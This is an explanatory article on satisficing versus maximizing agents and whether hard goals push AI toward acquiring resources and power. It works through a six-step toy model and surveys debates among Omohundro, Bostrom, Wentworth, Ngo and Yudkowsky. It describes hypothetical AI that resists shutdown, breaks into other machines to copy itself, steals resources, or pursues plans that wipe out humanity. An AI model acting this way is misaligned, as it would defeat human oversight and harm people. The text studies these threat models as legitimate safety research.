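# Goal difficulty, agent capability and power-seeking in satisficing agents

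## What are satisficers, power-seeking and relative difficulty?

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. A maximizer, the standard agent in economic theory and in much writing on artificial intelligence, looks for the best plan and takes it. The difference matters in AI safety because of a long-standing worry that an AI trying to get as much as possible of some quantity can nearly always use more money, computing power or influence, and so has a reason to keep gathering them. Satisficing is one form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal only as hard as necessary and then stopping. A satisficer might not seek money or influence when its goal is easy for it, but might need them when the goal is hard.

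### Satisficing

The idea of satisficing goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who computes which of his alternatives ranks highest on a stable scale of preferences. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon noted that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so a rational seller might accept $16,000 despite preferring $25,000. He used the verb "satisfice" in a sequel the following year. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of later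 work, defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of a search. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for a clearly good line, he cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

Simon compared this kind of search to feasibility testing in linear programming. A planner checks whether a programme stays within the given work force and steel-making capacity, and a required pay-off is one more inequality to satisfy. The comparison assumes that these limits are fixed, but an agent that can acquire resources, by hiring workers or building steel mills, can make an infeasible target feasible.

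In Simon's account, an agent that finds no satisfactory option may lower its aspiration level until some option meets it, or it may widen the set of alternatives it considers. The more persistent the organism, the more it widens the search and the less it lowers its aspiration level. If engineers give an artificial agent a fixed target, it can only search more widely, and some of the plans it finds may begin with getting more resources.

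A recent learning rule has the same fork built into its formula. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that chooses again and again among options with unknown chances of reward. At each step it picks the option with the largest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on option $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the average reward from it, and $S$ is the aspiration level. Suppose $S$ is 0.8 and two options have both averaged 0.5, one over 90% of the trials and the other over 10%. Their scores are −0.27 and −0.03, so the agent turns to the one it has tried less. Had both averaged 0.9, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.01, and the agent would stay with the familiar one. When no option can reach $S$, exploration never settles; in simulations, adjusting the level in the light of evidence reduced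 the agent's losses. This agent has no way of acquiring anything, so its restlessness does no harm. But its behaviour does change in kind once the target is out of reach.

For artificial agents in general, the usual definition replaces Simon's two-valued pay-off with a threshold on expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a threshold $t$, a satisficer accepts any plan $\pi$ for which

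$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \ge t.$$

A maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that maximizing is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are. The same is true of satisficing, because a threshold can be set for any utility function.

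The threshold definition is looser than Simon's rule in one respect, because Simon's agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. A plan with a 90% chance of utility 1 and a 10% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, so it meets a threshold of 0.8 even though it fails one time in ten. The definition also doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent adopts. That depends on the agent's selection rule, which might be to take the first plan found, the one that uses the fewest resources, or one at random. Simon recognized this gap too. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another, and Simon had no theory to predict which mate the player would find first.

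### Instrumental convergence

The general reason to expect a maximizer to gather resources is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power. For example, in an abstract that appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor imagines an expected-utility maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

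The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" towards self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources, among other things. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot, which will resist being switched off because it can't play chess once it is off. He also expected the robot to break into other machines to copy itself, and to steal resources, unless its designers took great care. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy, and he argued that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

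The important word in Omohundro's sentence is "better". Any improvement matters to a maximizer, but a satisficer with a plan that already meets its threshold needs none. The sentence can therefore be true of a satisficer's goal without giving the satisficer a reason to acquire anything.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that certain instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it,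 because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad holds that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it. Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds an element of truth in the thesis, but he doubts how much it predicts, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

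The thesis also refers implicitly to the best plan. The entry *Instrumental convergence* in Arbital, an online reference work, gives a rough test: a strategy is convergent if at least 90% of a broad class of utility functions have best findable policies that use it. A strategy can help achieve a goal and still fail this test. One can get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but a $400 ticket does the same job and leaves more money for everything else. The test is meant for maximizers. A satisficer whose utility function covers only the arrival would accept either ticket. Predicting what it does requires considering all the plans above its threshold and how many of them acquire resources.

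Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. It is easy to confuse with success-conditioned convergence, a term the AI researcher Alex Turner coined for the claim that most *plans* that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Even if most plans for a goal are dangerous, what an agent does still depends on how it chooses among them.

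### Resource acquisition and power-seeking

An agent's endowment is the resources, skills and time it has before it acquires more. Resource acquisition means increasing the agent's money, computing power, access or influence beyond that endowment. Power-seeking is broader and includes any action to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. For example, an agent that blocks its own shutdown seeks power without acquiring anything new. Tarsney accordingly counts self-preservation as a form of power-seeking, along with the pursuit of resources, information and cognitive enhancement.

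We can infer little about harm from these categories. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting resources that others hold. A software agent with a large translation job could earn a fee on a smaller job and spend it on faster processors, or it could break into a data centre. Either would give it more resources. Thorstad describes a similar range in people's behaviour. He hopes to be paid every month, few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. So counting the plans that acquire resources would not give the number of dangerous plans, and proving that a goal requires more resources would not by itself show that pursuing it threatens anyone.

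### Relative difficulty

A goal is easy or hard only for a particular agent. Relative difficulty is how much the goal demands compared with what the agent can achieve from its endowment alone. Write $V(e)$ for the highest level that any plan can reach from endowment $e$ without acquiring more, and $t$ for the threshold. Where the goal is an amount of output, relative difficulty is simply the ratio

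$$d = \frac{t}{V(e)}.$$

Suppose the translating agent can finish 200 pages in a week on its current hardware. An order for 50 pages then has a relative difficulty of 0.25, and an order for 1,000 pages has a relative difficulty of 5. If its owners double its hardware and it works twice as fast, the relative difficulties of the same orders fall to 0.125 and 2.5. Expected utility has no natural zero, so when the goal is a level of expected utility, the ratio means little and only whether $t$ is above or below $V(e)$ matters.

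The agent has a good-enough plan that works without acquiring new resources if and only if $t$ is no higher than $V(e)$. Shinriki and colleagues similarly call a task "realizable" if at least one option has an expected reward at or above the aspiration level. Relative difficulty adds the condition that the agent reaches that level without new resources. Neither notion describes what *most* good-enough plans look like when the goal is within reach.

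Hard goals are often confused with open-ended ones. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every human to run medical trials. Such a system may be well able to cure cancer. The problem is the phrase "as quickly as possible", which gives it a use for more test subjects however capable it is. Conversely, building a single bridge has a definite end but may still be far beyond an agent's means.

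How certain an agent must be that it has achieved its goal is separate from how difficult the goal is. Delivering a parcel may be easy, but an agent required to be 99.9999% certain that it arrived can still have reason to keep checking.

How difficult a goal is and how much it involves the outside world are separate questions. Booking a restaurant is easy and takes place entirely in the world. Beating a grandmaster is very hard for a weak chess program, but if the program can only plan sequences of chess moves, none of its plans will acquire a processor or a dollar. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critique by Responsible Intelligent Systems in Utrecht, rejects Omohundro's argument on similar grounds, because a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space of the game. Omohundro, however, was describing a machine that models its own hardware and can act on other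 computers. According to Arbital, an agent will see more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more. An agent without that understanding could still learn to acquire computing power through trial and error.

### The claim in two halves

The claim about easy goals is that most good-enough plans acquire no resources when the threshold is far below what the agent can achieve with its endowment. The claim about hard goals is that nearly all good-enough plans acquire resources when the threshold is near or above that level.

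The claims about easy and hard goals can each fail without the other. A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so a plan that produces a hundred times the required output is also good enough, and such plans might be the majority even for an easy goal. If most ways of translating 50 pages involved gathering processors, the claim about easy goals would be false, but the agent with 1,000 pages to translate in a week would still need more hardware. For hard goals, acquisition is unavoidable by definition once $t$ exceeds $V(e)$, so the claim is open to doubt mainly just below that point, where many plans might still succeed through careful use of the endowment alone. Above that point, there may be no good-enough plan at all if even an agent with far more resources could not reach the target.

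## How does the share of good-enough plans that acquire resources change as a goal gets harder?

The easiest way to see how this share changes as a goal approaches the limit of an agent's starting resources is to count the plans by hand in a small model. The model below is invented for illustration.

### A six-step model

An agent has six steps. At each step it either works, which adds its current capacity to its output, or invests, which doubles its capacity. Capacity starts at 1 and output at 0, and the agent succeeds if its final output is at least $g$. If W stands for work and I for invest, the run WWIWWW produces 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, and WWWWWW produces 6.

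The agent's endowment here is a capacity of 1 and six time steps. Without investing, it can produce at most 6, so $V(e) = 6$ and a target $g$ has a relative difficulty of $g/6$. If it invests, it can produce at most 32, either by investing four times and working twice at a capacity of 16, or by investing five times and working once at a capacity of 32.

If the agent chooses each step by tossing a fair coin, all 64 possible runs are equally likely. With a target of $g = 3$, four runs fall short: IIIIII produces nothing, WIIIII produces 1, and WWIIII and IWIIII each produce 2. In eight of the 60 successful runs, the agent works for the first three steps and reaches its target before investing anything. In the other 52, or 87% of the successful runs, it invests at least once before reaching the target. The table gives the same count for other targets. Its last column is for a more cautious agent,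 which invests with probability 1/10 at each step.

| Target $g$ | Relative difficulty | Successful runs, of 64 | Successes without investing first | Share that invest first, fair coin | Share that invest first, cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 63 | 32 | 49% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 62 | 16 | 74% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 60 | 8 | 87% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 58 | 4 | 93% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 54 | 2 | 96% | 40% |
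| 6 | 1.00 | 50 | 1 | 98% | 43% |
| 7 | 1.17 | 44 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 5.33 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 33 | 5.50 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The claim that most good-enough plans for easy goals acquire no resources barely holds for the coin-tossing agent even at $g = 1$, where 51% of successful runs finish without investing. At $g = 2$, only a third of what the agent could produce unaided, it invests first in about three quarters of successful runs. For the cautious agent, the claim holds up to $g = 6$, the limit of its endowment, where most successes still come from work alone. At $g = 7$ none do. Because of its caution, the agent's chance of success drops from 93% at $g = 6$ to 33% at $g = 7$, while the coin-tossing agent's drops only from 78% to 69%.

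A high share of successful runs that invest doesn't mean that investing helped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of routes to catastrophe, warn against this inference because most successful runs may pass through a state even if aiming for it doesn't improve an agent's chances. The model contains such cases. At $g = 3$, a coin-tossing agent succeeds in 30 cases out of 32 whether its first step is investment or work, yet 87% of successful runs invest before they succeed. At $g = 1$, investing first is slightly harmful: it leads to success in 31 cases out of 32, while working first guarantees it. Investing first begins to raise the chance of success at $g = 4$, and by $g = 7$ the chance is 81% for investing first and 56% for working first.

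### Three regimes

The agent can reach targets up to 6 with or without investing. It can reach targets from 7 to 32 only by investing, and it cannot reach targets above 32.

When the goal is within the agent's reach, what it does depends on its selection rule. An agent that wants to finish in the fewest steps only works when $g = 1$. It is indifferent between WW and IW at $g = 2$, since both take two steps, and between WWW and IWW at $g = 3$, since both take three. From $g = 4$ it strictly prefers to invest, because IWW reaches 4 in three steps and working alone takes four. An agent that avoids investing whenever it can starts investing only at $g = 7$. An agent that maximizes output ignores $g$ and invests four or five times even when the goal is a single unit.

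For targets from 7 to 32, these agents all invest, but by different amounts. The target determines only the minimum number of investments, which is one for targets from 7 to 10, two from 11 to 16, three from 17 to 24, and four from 25 to 32. At $g = 7$, the reluctant agent can double its capacity once and stop. The agent in a hurry invests two or three times, because IIWW and IIIW both finish in four steps. The maximizer increases its capacity at least sixteenfold.

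The boundary at 6 has a counterpart in a proof about maximizers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. The agent doesn't care what happens in one of them but can take resources from it to use elsewhere. They call a way of getting those resources a "cheap lunch" if the agent eventually gets back the resources it used, as when solar panels generate as much energy as went into making them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The agent may not follow that strategy, since other optimal strategies may leave the region alone.

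Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result for cases where the resources improve what the agent can achieve. Let $u$ be the best outcome the agent can achieve elsewhere without them. If a cheap lunch in the region would let the agent do better than $u$, every optimal strategy takes resources from there. A satisficer has to take them only if its threshold is above $u$. Here $u$ corresponds to $V(e)$. In the six-step model it is 6, and a maximizer exceeds it whenever it can.

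Speed gives an agent a reason to acquire resources well before it has to. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, analyse an online game in which the player collects cookies and can spend them on items that produce more cookies. If the player's current rate is $G$ cookies per second, and an item costs $y$ cookies and adds $x$ to the rate, then a player who wants to reach $M$ cookies as soon as possible should buy the item if and only if

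$$\frac{M}{y} \ge 1 + \frac{G}{x}.$$

Suppose the player starts with no cookies and a rate of 1 cookie per second, and each item costs 10 cookies and adds 1 to the rate. For a target below 20 cookies, the player should just wait. At 20, buying one item makes no difference, because the player needs ten seconds to afford it and ten more to reach the target at the doubled rate. For a target of 100 cookies, the player should buy eight items (a ninth breaks even) and will finish in about 38 seconds instead of 100. To finish fastest, the player should make all purchases first, each as soon as they can afford it, and then wait. The six-step model also favours investing early, because swapping a step of work with an investment right after it doubles what that step produces.

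A player of *Cookie Clicker* with no deadline never has to buy anything, because the initial rate of one cookie per second is enough to reach any finite target eventually. If the player has only 50 seconds, a target of 100 cookies does require purchases. Time is part of an agent's endowment, so a tighter deadline can turn a goal that was within its means into one that requires more resources. Demaine and colleagues also study a version where the goal is a production rate. The player then has to buy items to reach any rate above the initial one, because the goal itself is to have more capacity.

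### The ratio condition

Doubling soon pays for the step it costs, so the six-step model is generous to investment. The general case requires less structure. Divide the plans open to an agent into those that acquire resources and those that don't. Let $p$ be the fraction of all plans that acquire resources, $A(t)$ the fraction of those acquiring plans that reach threshold $t$, and $N(t)$ the fraction of the non-acquiring plans that reach it. Among the plans that reach $t$, the share that acquire resources is

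$$s(t) = \frac{p\,A(t)}{p\,A(t) + (1-p)\,N(t)}.$$

This is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of good-enough plans that acquire resources for each one that doesn't:

$$\frac{s(t)}{1-s(t)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{A(t)}{N(t)}.$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the ratio of acquiring to non-acquiring plans before the threshold is applied, so it doesn't change with $t$. As long as some plans of each kind reach the threshold, the acquiring share rises with $t$ exactly when $A(t)/N(t)$ rises. Once only acquiring plans reach $t$, $N(t)$ is zero and the share is 1. The formula also works if an agent is more likely to consider some plans than others, with probabilities in place of the fractions. It does not cover an agent that searches for the plan that takes the least time or effort.

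The two factors can have opposite effects on the share. Suppose only 1% of an agent's plans acquire resources, and those plans are ten times as likely as the others to reach the threshold. About 9% of its good-enough plans then acquire resources. For the share to reach 90%, plans that acquire resources would have to be 891 times as likely to succeed. That can happen when the threshold is just below the limit of what the agent's endowment allows, if hardly any plan reaches it without acquiring resources, but it is a demanding condition. Beyond that limit, only plans that acquire resources succeed, so they make up all of the good-enough plans, however rare they are. If they are one in a million of all plans, an agent that searches at random may never find one.

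The steady climb in the table also depends on the agent stopping once it succeeds, because the table counts a run as acquiring only if the agent invests *before* then. A satisficer that commits to a whole six-step plan may go on to invest afterwards, since the definition of satisficing doesn't rule out superfluous steps. If we count every successful plan that contains an investment anywhere, WWWWWW is the only one left out. The share then falls slightly, from 98.4% (62 out of 63) at $g = 1$ to 98.0% (49 out of 50) at $g = 6$, before jumping to 100% at $g = 7$. It falls because $A$ declines while $N$ stays at 1 through $g = 6$.

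Statisticians call the ratio condition the hazard rate order and use it to compare the lifetimes of devices. Belzunce, Martínez-Riquelme and Pereda (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Some Stochastic Orders of Discrete Random Variables*, define the hazard rate at a given age as the probability that a device fails at that age if it has lasted that long. For plans, output replaces age, so the hazard rate at 5 units is the fraction of plans producing at least 5 units that produce exactly 5. $A(t)/N(t)$ never falls as $t$ rises if, at every level of output, the hazard rate of non-acquiring plans is at least as high as that of acquiring plans.

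Acquiring plans can do better at every threshold and still make up a smaller share of the good-enough plans as the goal gets harder. Doing better at every threshold is called the usual stochastic order. The hazard rate order implies it, but according to *Stochastic Comparisons of Second-Order Statistics* (2022), the reverse does not hold in general. Suppose half of an agent's plans acquire resources, and 80% of these reach a modest target and 30% reach an ambitious one. Of the other half, 40% reach the modest target and 20% reach the ambitious one. Acquiring plans are more likely to reach either target, but their share of the good-enough plans falls from 67% for the modest target to 60% for the ambitious one.

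A theorem by Belzunce and colleagues identifies one pattern that produces such a reversal. It concerns the probability that an acquiring plan produces exactly a given output, divided by the same probability for a non-acquiring plan. If this ratio is below 1 at zero output, rises to a peak at some intermediate output and then falls, $A(t)/N(t)$ also rises at first and falls later. The theorem assumes that non-acquiring plans can reach every output that acquiring plans can, so it applies to goals the agent can reach without acquiring resources. Making such a goal harder can reduce the share of good-enough plans that acquire resources.

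Claims about what "most plans" involve are claims about $s(t)$, but they usually don't give figures for $p$, $A$ or $N$. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a dialogue with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines ranking all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because "you need power to do stuff". This is a plausible reason to think $A$ exceeds $N$, but it doesn't show that their ratio keeps growing or that the system given the task lacks the means to cure cancer.

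In the comments on the dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure for each goal, he asked what made curing cancer one of the dangerous ones. Another commenter replied that an agent with enough resources to solve a problem would just solve it and not "bother looking elsewhere", though he doubted that many worthwhile problems were like this. That reply depends on how the agent chooses among plans as well as on the resources it starts with. An agent that prefers faster plans might seek more resources anyway, as the fastest six-step agent does from $g = 4$.

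### Goals for which extra resources do not help

For some goals, acquiring resources uses up time and contributes nothing. Consider a nurse who has to watch a patient for $g$ hours out of the next six. More equipment won't make an hour pass faster, and an hour spent ordering equipment is an hour not spent watching. To represent this in the six-step model, let each step of work add 1 to output whatever the agent's capacity, so that investing only wastes steps. The coin-tossing agent then gives these results:

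| Target $g$ | Successful runs, of 64 | Successes without investing first | Share that invest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 32 | 49% |
| 2 | 57 | 16 | 72% |
| 3 | 42 | 8 | 81% |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

At $g = 6$ the agent has no steps to spare, so the only successful plan is to work for all six steps. A target of 7 is impossible. The beyond-means regime has disappeared, and the hardest achievable goal is the one for which no successful plan invests.

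The first four rows also show that most of the early rise in the original model does not come from the value of resources. Between $g = 1$ and $g = 3$, the share rises from 49% to 81% when investment is useless, compared with 49% to 87% in the original model. A harder goal takes longer, which gives an agent that chooses its steps at random more chances to invest. The two versions differ clearly only at $g = 5$ and above.

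Some systems have no plans that acquire resources. For a chess program that can only plan sequences of moves, $p = 0$, so the share is zero however strong the opponent is, and the ratio $A(t)/N(t)$ is undefined. Several commenters on the Wentworth dialogue said that chess programs are safe because of this restriction, and warned that a general system asked to win at chess would have many more plans to choose from.

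### Goals for which acquiring resources provokes opposition

Acquiring resources can also have drawbacks, even when having them is useful. Sienicki and Sienicki show that an agent with additional options can always do at least as well as before, provided that its old options remain available with no added drawbacks. An agent that started with twice the capacity and all six steps left would be in that position. But they point out that acquiring resources takes time and may change the environment or provoke responses that make the resources less valuable. Tarsney likewise notes that most choices involve trade-offs, so one real option rarely leaves open everything that another does. He quotes the philosopher Gallow, who says that defining power as an ability without drawbacks makes it easy to prove that power is useful, and "for that very reason" uninteresting.

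Opposition can cancel the benefit, as in a contest between three fighters with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Two of them fight, and the winner faces the third. The stronger fighter wins each bout but loses as much strength as the beaten one had. Whoever sits out the first bout wins the contest. If 5 fights 3, for example, the winner has a strength of 2 left and loses to 4. Now let the fighter with a strength of 4 train until he reaches 6, and suppose the other two always force the strongest into the first bout. He can no longer win, because he would have only 1 left against 3 after beating 5, or 3 left against 5 after beating 3. He would need a strength of more than 8 to be sure of winning.

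If opposition grows with the scale of what an agent attempts, the acquiring share can fall as the goal gets harder. Suppose the earlier example, with its modest and ambitious targets, also has a third target so high that an agent gathering resources for it alarms its competitors. Only 5% of acquiring plans reach this target, compared with 10% of the others. The acquiring share is then 67% for the modest target, 60% for the ambitious one and 33% for the third.

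Opposition can make a goal impossible for a satisficer that could otherwise have reached it by investing. In a variant of the original six-step model, each investment carries a 10% chance that someone notices and halts the run, and the agent requires a plan with at least an 80% chance of success. It can still reach any target up to 6 by work alone. A target between 7 and 10 takes one investment, which leaves a 90% chance of success, and one between 11 and 16 takes two, which leaves 81%. Targets of 17 or more need at least three investments, which leave at most a 73% chance, so no plan is good enough. The beyond-means regime therefore ends at 16 instead of 32. If the chance of being halted were 50% per investment, no plan that invests would meet the 80% requirement, so the regime would disappear and every target above 6 would be out of reach.

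## Is the danger in the successful plans or in how an agent chooses among them?

Some AI safety researchers hold that, for a hard enough goal, the successful plans are dangerous, so it hardly matters what kind of system produces them. Critics reply that plans have no effect until a system chooses one, so how it chooses matters. In the six-step model, the coin-tossing and cautious agents have the same possible runs but differ widely in how often they invest before succeeding.

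### The argument from difficulty

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is Raymond Arnold's paraphrase of a conversation he had with John Wentworth. Arnold's character starts by placing the problem inside the AI. A careful researcher trains a system to be honest and easy to interpret, but to do anything hard the system develops internal optimizers with aims of their own. Wentworth's character thinks this leaves something out. He asks Arnold to set agents aside and imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. His argument has four steps:

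1. The number of possible plans is exponentially large, and most of them don't work.
2. Most of the plans that might work acquire resources. They also rely on "consequentialism", which here means predicting what actions will lead to and choosing them for those results.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values. Those values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify, and a plan can be effective without respecting them.
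4. Plans that cure cancer and also respect human values are therefore a tiny part of the plans that cure cancer, and the hard part is finding one.

None of the steps mentions motives, so Wentworth's character applies them equally to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He thinks many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding perhaps half of them reasonable. Arnold sees two problems with reading each plan and rejecting the bad ones. People may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. He isn't sure that training the oracle to offer only reasonable-looking plans would help, since it might then offer plans whose harm is hidden.

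The third step is more doubtful than the second. It treats all ways of getting resources as equally available, but people have built markets, banks and contracts that make some of the harmless ways easy. For a system with a budget, ordering a laboratory test is a much simpler plan than stealing one.

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a version of the argument that specifies how to draw the plans. He imagines picking a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve a technological feat far beyond present human abilities, such as whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain). He expects that carrying out such a plan would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Alex Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) quotes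 and disputes this argument.

One reason he gives is that a plan that succeeds at something so hard usually involves gaining knowledge and technology with many other uses. Another is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. People are both resources and threats, because an AI could use the matter they are made of and depend on, and they could build a rival AI.

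Whether extra steps for gathering resources become common among successful plans depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose shorter plans count for more, with each additional bit of length halving a plan's weight. Take a direct plan with a chance of success $s$, and a longer version that spends $k$ more bits on gathering resources and has a chance of success $s'$. Given that the plan we drew succeeds, the odds that it is the longer one rather than the direct one are

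$$2^{-k}\,\frac{s'}{s}.$$

Suppose the extra steps add ten bits to a plan's length and guarantee success. The longer plan is then about a hundredth as likely to be drawn as the direct plan if the direct plan works 10% of the time, but nearly a thousand times as likely if the direct plan works one time in a million. There may be many ways to add such steps, which would raise their combined share, but each addition makes up for its own length only if the direct plan was unlikely to work.

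A conclusion about random plans applies to AI only if AI systems produce plans that resemble random ones. Bensinger argues that machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, more like random plans than like those of a civilization of human geniuses. He acknowledges that neither is a particularly good approximation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, reaches a similar conclusion without random draws. In a written discussion with Shah in late 2021, he considered AI systems that do better research than people on how to make AI safe, and called them "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", whatever method they use. Yudkowsky thought that optimists avoid this conclusion by keeping their examples vague. He suspected that people asked about safety picture a system that gives a mathematician a hint about a proof, which is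 safe but changes little. When asked about usefulness, he suspected, they picture a system that gives instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which could change the world, but nobody could check what the instructions would do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning but thought such reasoning was frightening only if aimed at a bad goal. He also thought partial safeguards could help for a while. For example, if a system only states plans and people carry them out, a plan that leads to extinction has to be complicated enough that those people don't notice where it leads, so the problem becomes fatal only at a higher level of intelligence. Shah suggested that systems below that level could do useful work, such as matching the internal activity of neural networks to human concepts very well. Yudkowsky replied that this might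 reveal that an AI was planning to kill people without providing any way to change its plans.

### Ngo's question about where the line falls

Richard Ngo tried the cancer argument on nine tasks: beating a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument very likely failed for the poem, and he left open the five tasks from founding a billion-dollar company to solving the alignment problem. Since Wentworth's four steps can be written out for all nine, something other than those steps must separate the safe tasks from the dangerous ones.

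One answer is that curing cancer takes a high level of agency, at least for people. Ngo replied that people are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them at chess so easily. He asked why systems less agentic than people couldn't also beat them at curing cancer. He also found it suspicious that the things Yudkowsky said non-dangerous systems couldn't do were things most people couldn't do but Einstein could.

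A commenter on Arnold's dialogue suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis looked hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the world, so a system that could do it would probably be dangerous. Ngo said this made sense except for where it put the line, and asked why danger wouldn't begin with tasks half, twice or ten times as tricky.

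Isolation depends on the system's outputs as well as its task, as another commenter showed with the cancer example. Suppose a system can only design a chemical mixture for doctors to inject. In principle, the mixture could contain tiny robots that seize power and then use it to research a cure, but that plan needs an enormous number of coordinated parts, far more than a drug that kills the tumour. Now suppose the system can only write a program that runs on a server. It can't treat a single patient without first gaining influence over people and equipment, and seeking more power is then a much smaller step. The goal is the same in both cases, but the share of successful plans that involve acquiring resources may be very different, so a claim about "plans for curing cancer" is incomplete without a description of what the planner can do.

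Another participant in the discussion drew the line between safe and dangerous tasks at competition with people. A program that trades shares very well might make a billion dollars without being dangerous. But a company selling a real product in an established industry has to outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that is close to realizing that it could outwit humans in general. On this view, the threat comes from an ability the task requires, even if the plan contains nothing harmful.

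The commenter who thought that a well-endowed agent would simply solve its problem also proposed asking whether the agent would find it easier to solve the problem directly, using known-safe tactics and existing resources, or to seek power first. The commenter noted that a person told to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than learn the game. The purchase is harmless, but even a talented player with enough years to reach the target by practice could buy the program to save effort, so a sufficient endowment doesn't guarantee that an agent will rely on it.

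Ngo answered that an AI that is both highly intelligent and highly agentic would probably do undesirable things with almost any task, so its behavior on a particular task reveals little about that task. He was asking instead how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. He agreed that more agentic systems would do the tasks better, but he thought they weren't necessary for doing the tasks very well, so developers who select for very good performance might not end up with them. This resembles satisficing by the developers, who can stop at the first system that performs well enough.

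Ngo supported this with a point about comparative advantage, or what a system does well relative to its other abilities. He imagined someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it, he argued, because their intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world. Another commenter objected that the order might only reflect what people were interested in, and that a fair test would compare histories in which humanity's main goal was proving the hypothesis with histories in which it was taking over the world.

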